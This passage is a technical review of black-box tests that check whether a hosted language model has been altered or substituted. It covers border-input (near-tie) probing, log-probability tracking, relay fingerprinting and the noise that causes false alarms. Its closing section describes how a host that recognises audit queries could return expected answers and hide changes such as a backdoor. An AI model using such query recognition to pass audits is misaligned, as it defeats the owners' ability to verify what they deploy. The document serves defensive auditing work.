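The first two confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is mainly its lower cost. It was also much more sensitive to pruning, reaching an AUC of 0.9 when one weight in 1,024 was removed. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions needed one weight in 16 to be removed, and Model Equality Testing needed half.

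The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. They appear to cover one request per prompt each hour, but a test uses ten new requests, so running a complete log-probability test every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. That is still very cheap, but many services don't return log-probabilities. OpenRouter is a gateway to more than 60 providers, and only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded, each being one model served by one provider, returned them.

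### Why temperature matters

B3IT tries to extract similar information from the tokens alone. Its theory is based on the formula used earlier to assess ESF, in which the evidence from each sampled token depends on the variance of the logit shifts, weighted by the token probabilities and divided by the square of the temperature. Chauvin and colleagues treat this quantity as a squared signal-to-noise ratio and write it as

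SNR² = (1/T²) hᵀJᵀΣJh.

Here T is the temperature, h is the direction of the weight change, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, so Jh gives the logit shifts per unit of weight change. The vector p lists the token probabilities at temperature T, and the matrix Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ is used to compute the variance of the shifts under those probabilities.

The ratio determines how well any test can do. If the tester accepts a false-positive rate of 5% and sends n queries, the best possible test misses a small change with a probability of about

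Φ(1.645 − √n · SNR).

When only two tokens are plausible and one has probability p, SNR² is p(1 − p)/T² times the squared change in the gap between their logits. The table shows p(1 − p)/T² for several logit gaps and temperatures T.

| Gap between the two logits | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 19.7 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.0045 | practically zero |

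At a temperature of 1, a tied prompt provides only slightly more evidence per query than one with a gap of 1. At 0.1, it provides about 5,500 times as much. Suppose a change to the model shifts the gap by 0.05 and the tester wants to miss it only 1% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, detecting the change takes about 250 queries with a tied prompt and over a million with a gap of 1. At a temperature of 1, it takes about 25,000 with a tied prompt.

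Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature T approaches zero, SNR² falls to zero if a single token has the highest logit, because the other tokens' probabilities shrink exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows. If two or more tokens are exactly tied for the highest logit, their probabilities stay equal and SNR² grows without limit.

The second result requires that the change doesn't shift all the tied logits by the same amount. This condition holds for almost every direction of change. In the last layer, for example, each token has its own weights, so changing one token's weights shifts only that token's logit.

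What counts as "nearly tied" depends on the temperature. In the middle row of the table, a gap of 0.1 is almost as good as a tie at T = 0.1 but far worse at T = 0.01. For two tokens, p(1 − p)/T² is largest when the temperature is about 0.42 times the gap, so a tester who has found only near-ties could do better at a low positive temperature than at zero.

### Finding border inputs

The theory doesn't require the tester to know anything about the weights, as long as they can find prompts with ties. B3IT does this by trial and error:

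1. Choose prompts that are as short as possible, usually a single token.
2. Send each prompt three times at temperature zero, or the lowest temperature available, and read only the first token of each answer.
3. Keep any prompt that gets at least two different first tokens.
4. When there are enough prompts, send each one 50 times and record the answers.
5. At each later check, send each prompt three more times and compare the answers with the recorded ones.

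Chauvin and colleagues looked for short prompts among the vocabulary entries of 11 public tokenizers. When a model's tokenizer was unknown, as with Claude, they started with strings that many of the public tokenizers encode as one token.

They chose three draws per prompt in step 2 to minimise the expected number of requests needed to find one border input. If a prompt is evenly tied between two tokens, three draws produce both tokens 75% of the time and two draws do so 50% of the time. If a share f of candidate prompts are border inputs, finding one takes an expected 4/f requests with two draws per prompt and 4/f − 2/3 with three. Four draws are better than three only if f is above 75%.

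The saving of two-thirds of a request depends on stopping when the second answer differs from the first, but the published algorithm always sends all three requests. Without early stopping, two and three draws take exactly the same number of requests per border input found. The choice hardly matters anyway, because if 1% of prompts are border inputs, a tester needs about 400 requests to find each one, or 2,000 for a set of five.

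Three draws can also let through lopsided prompts. A prompt that gets one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a 27% chance of passing step 3, but it is farther from a tie and will usually be less sensitive to a small change. The 50 recorded answers would show how uneven the split is, so a tester could keep only the prompts with the most even splits. The published procedure takes the first ones that pass.

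### Where the ties come from

Logits are real numbers in theory, so two should almost never be exactly equal. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they observe to rounding and small variations between runs.

Anthropic's models compute next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that many other language models also use. Between 16 and 32, bf16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so true logits of 20.01 and 20.05 would both round to 20 and their tokens would be tied.

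Numerical differences between runs must sometimes move one token ahead of the other at temperature zero. Rounding can make two logits equal, but that alone doesn't explain why the answers vary, because software usually breaks ties the same way every time. In practice, this noise randomizes the choice between tokens, as temperature does in the theory. The two tokens needn't appear equally often, and a change to the model has to shift the gap between their logits by an amount comparable to the noise before the tester can see it. If the host made its computations perfectly repeatable, there would probably be no border inputs at temperature zero, and the tester would have to use a low positive temperature.

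Chauvin and colleagues' searches for border inputs on commercial services support this explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, Nebius's 8-bit copy gave 23 border inputs in 708 requests, while the 16-bit copies at Cerebras and SambaNova gave none in 6,000 requests each. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepInfra's 4-bit copy gave 157 in 999 requests, and DeepSeek's own service gave none in 6,000.

The DeepInfra figure means that nearly half of the prompts got varying answers. It seems unlikely that so many were close to a tie, so this service may be noisier than the others. Prompts from such a service are probably poor detectors, since a small shift won't much change the answers to a prompt that already vary despite a large gap.

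A border input on one provider's copy of a model is more likely than other inputs to be one on another provider's copy, with an odds ratio of 2.40. For two different models the ratio is 1.07, which indicates almost no relationship. A ratio of 2.40 is modest for copies that are supposed to be the same model, so the provider's hardware and software seem to matter a good deal. A tester should therefore search for border inputs on each service separately.

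Some services also treat temperature zero as a special case. Chauvin and colleagues found that many endpoints behaved differently at temperature zero than their behavior at very low temperatures would suggest. They suspect that special code handles that setting, and Anthropic's postmortem gives an example. In December 2024, the company found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, so it added a workaround for that setting.

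### What three new answers can show

In its simplest form, B3IT raises an alarm if the recorded answers contain a token that the new ones lack, or the other way round. For an even tie among k tokens, with n₁ recorded answers and n₂ new ones, the false-positive rate is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

With two tied tokens and 50 recorded answers, the first term is practically zero. The second is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, the probability that three new answers are all the same. An unchanged model therefore fails on a single prompt about a quarter of the time. With a three-way tie it fails 78% of the time, because three new answers usually miss at least one of the tied tokens.

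The test almost never misses a tie that breaks completely. If the changed model always returns one of the two tokens, the test misses the change only if all 50 recorded answers were that same token, which has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. But an unchanged model often looks as if its tie has broken. Chauvin and colleagues prove that for any test of a two-way tie with n answers from each model, the false-positive and miss rates add up to at least 2^−(n+1). For three answers, this minimum is 6.25%, a quarter of the simple test's total.

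Collecting ten new answers would solve the problem by reducing the false-positive rate for a two-way tie to 0.2%. Using several prompts also helps, but only if a mismatch on one prompt is not enough to raise the alarm. If it were enough, an unchanged model tested on five prompts would fail 76% of the time.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore average the total variation distance over five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. Suppose each prompt's recorded answers split 25 to 25 between two tokens, and each prompt is then sent three more times. Three identical new answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.167. The expected average is 0.25 for an unchanged model and 0.5 for a model in which all five ties have broken.

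An unchanged model reaches 0.5 only if all five prompts get three identical answers, which happens about once in 1,000 checks. If the tester also reports a change when four prompts get three identical answers and the fifth splits two to one, the false-positive rate rises to 1.6%. The looser rule can be worthwhile because a small change to the model may leave some ties intact. If a change breaks four of the five ties, the looser rule always detects it, while the strict rule does so only 25% of the time.

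Averaging also makes lopsided prompts less of a problem. With a 90–10 prompt, three new answers from an unchanged model are identical 73% of the time, which would usually trigger the simple test. But when all three are the common token, the distance is only 0.1.

### Results on altered open-weight models

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. They used an extended version of TinyChange with up to 4,096 fine-tuning steps and much weaker pruning and noise than before. They also mixed the test prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the numerical noise of a busy service.

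Of the 20,000 short prompts tested on each model, 105 to 1,182 (0.5% to 5.9%) were border inputs. OLMo-2-7B began every answer with the same token, so the second token was used instead.

Sending five prompts ten times each worked better than sending one prompt 50 times, as one would expect if a change breaks some ties but not others. Five prompts with three new answers each were chosen as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

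With those settings, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next best black-box method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost. It reached 0.88 at $67 a year, about 30 times as much.

Model Equality Testing normally samples at a temperature of 1, and using zero instead made it a stronger competitor to B3IT. This fits the theory, because a 50-token reply probably passes a few near-ties by chance, and at temperature zero a small change at one of them can change the rest of the text. But the tester also has to pay for all the other tokens, whereas with B3IT almost all the spending goes on the tie.

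The $2.20 covers 15 requests an hour, or about 131,000 a year, which is enough for a complete test every hour. The published $0.14 for log-probability tracking doesn't cover that much testing. A complete test every hour would cost about $1.40 with that method. Log-probability tracking is still the better choice where a service returns log-probabilities, since B3IT's accuracy approached but didn't exceed it.

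B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Chauvin and colleagues had measured how far such a step moves the weights of the smallest Qwen model, and the Euclidean distance over all half a billion weights was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. No individual weight can have moved farther than that, which is too little to change a bf16 weight near 0.01. The step must have altered only weights much closer to zero, yet across the nine models such steps changed the mix of first tokens often enough to detect.

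LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect with every method in the 2025 comparison, as it was with RESF. One LoRA step changed the same Qwen model's weights by only 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. Chauvin and colleagues suggest this is because LoRA can change the weights in far fewer independent directions.

B3IT's AUC of 0.9 averages over changes of very different sizes, from a single training step to the removal of all the weights. It also doesn't give the detection rate at any particular false-positive rate, so it can't show how many small changes B3IT would still detect at the very low false-positive rate needed by a tester who runs a check every hour.

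### Results on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues first measured how many live services have border inputs. They chose 131 inexpensive endpoints on OpenRouter, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts and on 76% with 2,000. They found the full set of five on 66% with 1,000 prompts and on 69% with 2,000.

Models that reason before they answer are harder to check. Chauvin and colleagues turned the reasoning off where possible. Otherwise they paid for some reasoning tokens and used the first word of the reasoning text, which raised coverage to 78%. Two endpoints at Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning text, so the method didn't work on them. Raising the temperature above zero uncovers more border inputs but makes them less selective.

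The monitoring ran earlier, on a different set of 93 endpoints, 53 of which had at least one border input. It lasted 23 days, with three new requests per prompt every 24 hours. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, and the initial search cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

A change counted only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Random variation is very unlikely to explain these results, since an unchanged model with evenly split prompts reaches 0.5 only about once in 1,000 checks. The rule may have missed real changes, though, because when a two-way tie breaks in favour of one token, the distance is close to 0.5 and can fall on either side. The rule works most reliably when the changed model returns tokens it didn't return before, as a replacement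 model probably would.

One of the eight was a replacement. According to its public changelog, the provider Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on 29 January 2026 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. This confirms that B3IT can detect a change on a live service, but almost any test should detect one that large.

Two more of the changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced on 23 January that it was redirecting that model to DeepSeek-V3.1, and Chauvin and colleagues think the other two providers may have made a similar switch. The causes of the remaining five are unknown.

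The earlier study of log-probabilities covered more services for longer. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before and counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

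Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. But most of the monitored models were open-weight, since OpenAI and xAI together accounted for only 33 of the 189 endpoints. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. Fireworks had the highest rate, with nine changes in 4.1 years.

The log-probability study found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and the eight changes in the B3IT study correspond to a rate of about 2.4. The two studies covered different endpoints at different times and counted changes by different rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that B3IT is more sensitive.

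## False alarms, missed changes and recognisable queries

A mismatch can come from new weights, a new system prompt, a different temperature or a rounding difference on a busy server. Only one of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues found on commercial services has a confirmed cause. A match does not prove that the model is unchanged, because many altered models give the same answers as the original to a few queries.

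### Why an unchanged model can give a different answer

He and colleagues reported no false positives in 2018 or 2019, but comparing answers directly avoids false alarms only if an intact model always gives the same output for the same input. Computers don't guarantee this. They round every number to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) gives an example in which the order of floating-point operations changes the result. Computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

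Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues that the calculations that produce a language model's answer don't need operations whose order depends on which core of the graphics card finishes first. It is disputing a common explanation, which holds that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and so the additions happen in an unpredictable order too. When the company's test program repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit.

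The company instead blames batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number varies with demand. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers alone. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at quiet and busy times, although the server would produce identical logits for an identical batch.

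In one demonstration, Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The results differed by up to 1,669. This is an extreme case, because some of the results exceed a million and come from even larger sums that nearly cancel out. The differences in a language model should be far smaller.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the batch size, the number of graphics cards or the card version can also significantly change a model's responses. In reasoning models, a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning. Comparing only the first token, as ESF and B3IT do, at least prevents such differences from building up.

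### How much margin a sample needs

Rounding noise and tampering both change the gap between a sample's two highest scores, and either can flip the label if the change exceeds the gap. A sample with a smaller gap is therefore more sensitive to both.

Suppose noise shifts the gap by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation r, and tampering adds an independent shift with standard deviation s. The label of a sample with margin m then differs from the recorded one with probability 1 − Φ(m/r) if the model is intact and 1 − Φ(m/√(r² + s²)) if it has changed.

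| Margin | Intact model | Changed model, s = 10r | Changed model, s = r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| r | 16% | 46% | 24% |
| 3r | 0.13% | 38% | 1.7% |
| 5r | practically zero | 31% | 0.02% |

At an exact tie, a single answer can't reveal a change, because an intact model gives a different answer as often as a changed model does. A margin of three times the noise almost eliminates false alarms and lowers the detection rate for the larger change only from 50% to 38%. Ten independent samples with that margin would raise a false alarm in 1.3% of checks and miss the larger change 0.8% of the time. They would rarely detect a change as small as the noise. To detect a change that small, the tester has to compare the frequencies of many answers, as B3IT does.

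An owner can measure the noise in advance by running the reference model with different batch sizes and on different machines, and can then discard any sample whose answer varies. Repeating the test on one idle machine isn't enough, because if the computation repeats exactly, a thousand runs give no more information than one. The 2018 experiments by He and colleagues ran on a server with a single graphics card, so their zero false positives are weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur on a large commercial service.

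The acceptable false-positive rate also depends on how often the tester runs the check. Hourly monitoring means 8,760 checks a year, so a rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms, compared with the 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year found in the log-probability study of commercial services. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the false alarms to about one a year if the checks were independent. But a busy period could affect both checks, so the tester should repeat a failed check at a different time of day.

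### What repeatable serving would do to border inputs

B3IT relies on the variation that causes false alarms in other tests. Thinking Machines proposes removing that variation by adding up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires changes to matrix multiplication, attention, and the step that rescales each layer's values. It can slow the server down, especially when batches are small.

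The effects on B3IT are inferred. Repeatable serving would leave no border inputs to find at temperature zero, and it could also cause a false alarm. If a host adopted it during monitoring, each existing border input would settle on one token. B3IT would then report a change even though the weights were the same, and the result would look just like a real change that had broken every tie.

A tester who searched for near-ties at a low positive temperature could then run the checks at temperature zero. If a change to the model were large enough to overcome each gap and equally likely to favour either answer, half the prompts would get a new answer on average. With seven independent prompts, the chance of missing the change would be below 1%, compared with the 15 queries that B3IT uses now.

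Border inputs would therefore become harder to find but easier to use, because one changed answer would be enough to show that something had changed. That change might not be in the weights, however. Thinking Machines notes that its results can differ between graphics cards and software versions, so a host that upgraded its servers could trigger the alarm.

### The same model with different settings

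Relays are services that resell access to other companies' models. Customers name the model they want but can't see which one answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a test for relays and measure how the test's results change when a relay serves the right model with different settings.

The test uses simple questions rather than boundary inputs, asking the model to pick from a list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to pick some options more often than others, so the frequencies of their choices form a fingerprint. The tester puts each of five questions to a trusted copy of the model 1,000 times and to the relay 50 times, for a total of 250 relay requests per audit.

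For each question j, Pearson's chi-squared test gives a p-value pⱼ, the probability of a difference at least this large if both services choose in the same way. Miao and colleagues combine the five p-values by calculating

T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

and converting T back into a single p-value. The tangent grows very quickly as pⱼ approaches zero, so one revealing question can decide the result. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is 0.0005.

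If both services give the same single answer to a question every time, the algorithm sets that question's p-value to 1. Applied literally, the formula then produces an infinitely negative tangent, which cancels the evidence from the other four questions. An implementation should leave such a question out of the average.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, using each in turn as the advertised model and the other 15 as substitutes, which gave 240 pairs. Most pairs had an average p-value between 0.0001 and 0.001. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with an average of about 0.005. When the relay served the advertised model, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6.

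For the four models examined more closely, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. This figure gives equal weight to all 16 models that the relay might serve, only one of which is genuine. The false-positive rate could therefore be as high as 8%, compared with the intended 5%.

They then kept the genuine model but changed its settings. They tried 26 changes for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash and 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and ran 100 audits for each combination of model and setting.

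| Size of the change | Examples | How often the test flagged the genuine model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A neutral system prompt, a temperature of 0.9 instead of 1.0, a shorter output limit | At most 31% for Claude; often, under some settings, for the other three |
| Moderate | Instructions to answer directly, in lower case or in JSON format | 99% to 100% for DeepSeek; varied widely for Claude and GLM |
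| Large | A persona, a preference for the last option, a temperature near zero | 100% for GPT; 94% to 100% for GLM; 100% under most settings for Claude and DeepSeek, but 0% under some |

The zeros in the last row are surprising, since the test should flag even an unchanged service about five times in 100. The weakness in the formula could explain them if the question always gets the same answer from both services.

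Whether these results count as false alarms depends on what the tester wants to know. A customer may want to find out about a hidden system prompt, but would be wrong to accuse the relay of substituting another model on that basis. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test alone can't distinguish a substitution from added tools, document retrieval or other changes to the service.

The percentages don't apply to sensitive samples, which work differently. Near-tied prompts are probably at least as easy to disrupt, because an added instruction can shift the logits on every prompt, and even a small shift can reverse a near-tie.

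Changing only the temperature can make a model look like a different one. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared fingerprints of 41 models on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Lowering a model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved its fingerprint by 0.975 on average, while different models from the same family were 0.943 apart. The paper's solution is to store fingerprints of each model at several settings and find the nearest match. This identified the right model out of 115 about 81% of the time, even though the stored fingerprints covered only temperatures above 0.7 and the tests went down to 0.1. An owner could similarly record the reference model's answers to sensitive prompts at several temperatures.

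A tester who finds a mismatch can also compare the relay's answers with stored fingerprints of possible substitutes. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, where the right substitute was always among the candidates, ten answers per question were enough to identify it 99.9% of the time. If a hidden prompt had caused the mismatch, the calculation would still select the best-fitting candidate. Including the advertised model under several settings among the candidates would reduce this risk.

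*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem by asking for obscure numerical facts that the reference model recalls consistently, even if wrongly. It detected all 155 substitutions by models that were cheaper or in the same price tier, with no false alarms in 16 controls, though that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 17%. Because the answers are so stable, the method is probably poor at detecting small changes to the weights.

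### What matching answers can't prove

If a sample has a positive margin, a small enough change to the weights will not change its label. Let m be the margin and G the length of its gradient with respect to the weights. A small weight change of length d alters the margin by at most about Gd, so the label stays the same if d is less than about m/G. With several samples, the smallest of these limits is still above zero, and any weight change smaller than that passes the whole test.

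The two-weight classifier with weights (1, −1) shows how much a weight can change without being detected. The samples (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) lie on opposite sides of its boundary. If the second weight stays at −1, both samples keep their labels for any first weight between about 0.981 and 1.019. Samples closer to the boundary would narrow this range but not reduce it to a single value.

Eight samples can't distinguish all possible weight settings, even though computers store weights with limited precision and a very narrow range might in principle contain no other model. With ten possible labels per sample, there are 10⁸ possible sets of answers, or about 27 bits. ResNet20, the smallest network in the timing comparison, has 0.27 million 32-bit parameters, or 8.6 million bits. An enormous number of different weight settings must therefore give the same eight answers. Giving every setting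 its own set of answers would take at least 2.6 million samples.

Even unlimited queries could at best verify the model's behaviour, not prove that its weights are unchanged. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the file and its hash but leaves the model's function the same. No query can detect this change, though an owner has no reason to worry about it.

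How much a match should reassure the owner depends on the kind of change they suspect. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the host has compressed the model, and the test misses compression 1% of the time. If the test raises no false alarms, a match lowers the probability of compression to 0.1%. If the owner instead thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor that works through neurons the samples barely activate, and the test misses it 90% of the time, a match lowers the probability only to 9%. An owner who reports a match should therefore state which changes the samples have detected in trials, and how often.

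### When the host can tell which queries are tests

These calculations assume that the host treats test queries like any others, which is why He and colleagues kept their samples close to natural images. Bai and colleagues tested IBSF against an adaptive attacker who retrains the model, but not against one who recognises the queries.

Hoque and colleagues tested five methods and found that, when the host knows which method the owner uses, recognisable queries lose their efficiency advantage over ordinary inputs. They also found that hiding the queries reduces their sensitivity or makes the search for them fail more often. Newer tests for language models don't remove the problem. Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions that resemble normal requests, but they don't claim security against a host who recognises them perfectly. Miao and colleagues leave the case of relays that recognise audit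 requests to future work.

If a host can recognise test queries, a match is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, because the host can return the answer the owner expects. Mismatches are mostly unaffected, since the host has no reason to create one. A match is also still as useful when checking for accidents such as bit flips, misrouted requests and faulty updates, because nobody is trying to hide them.

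An owner who suspects the host of changing the model can't rely on the seven or eight queries that the average flip rates for SDBF and IBSF imply. Ordinary inputs are safer, though they take many more queries.
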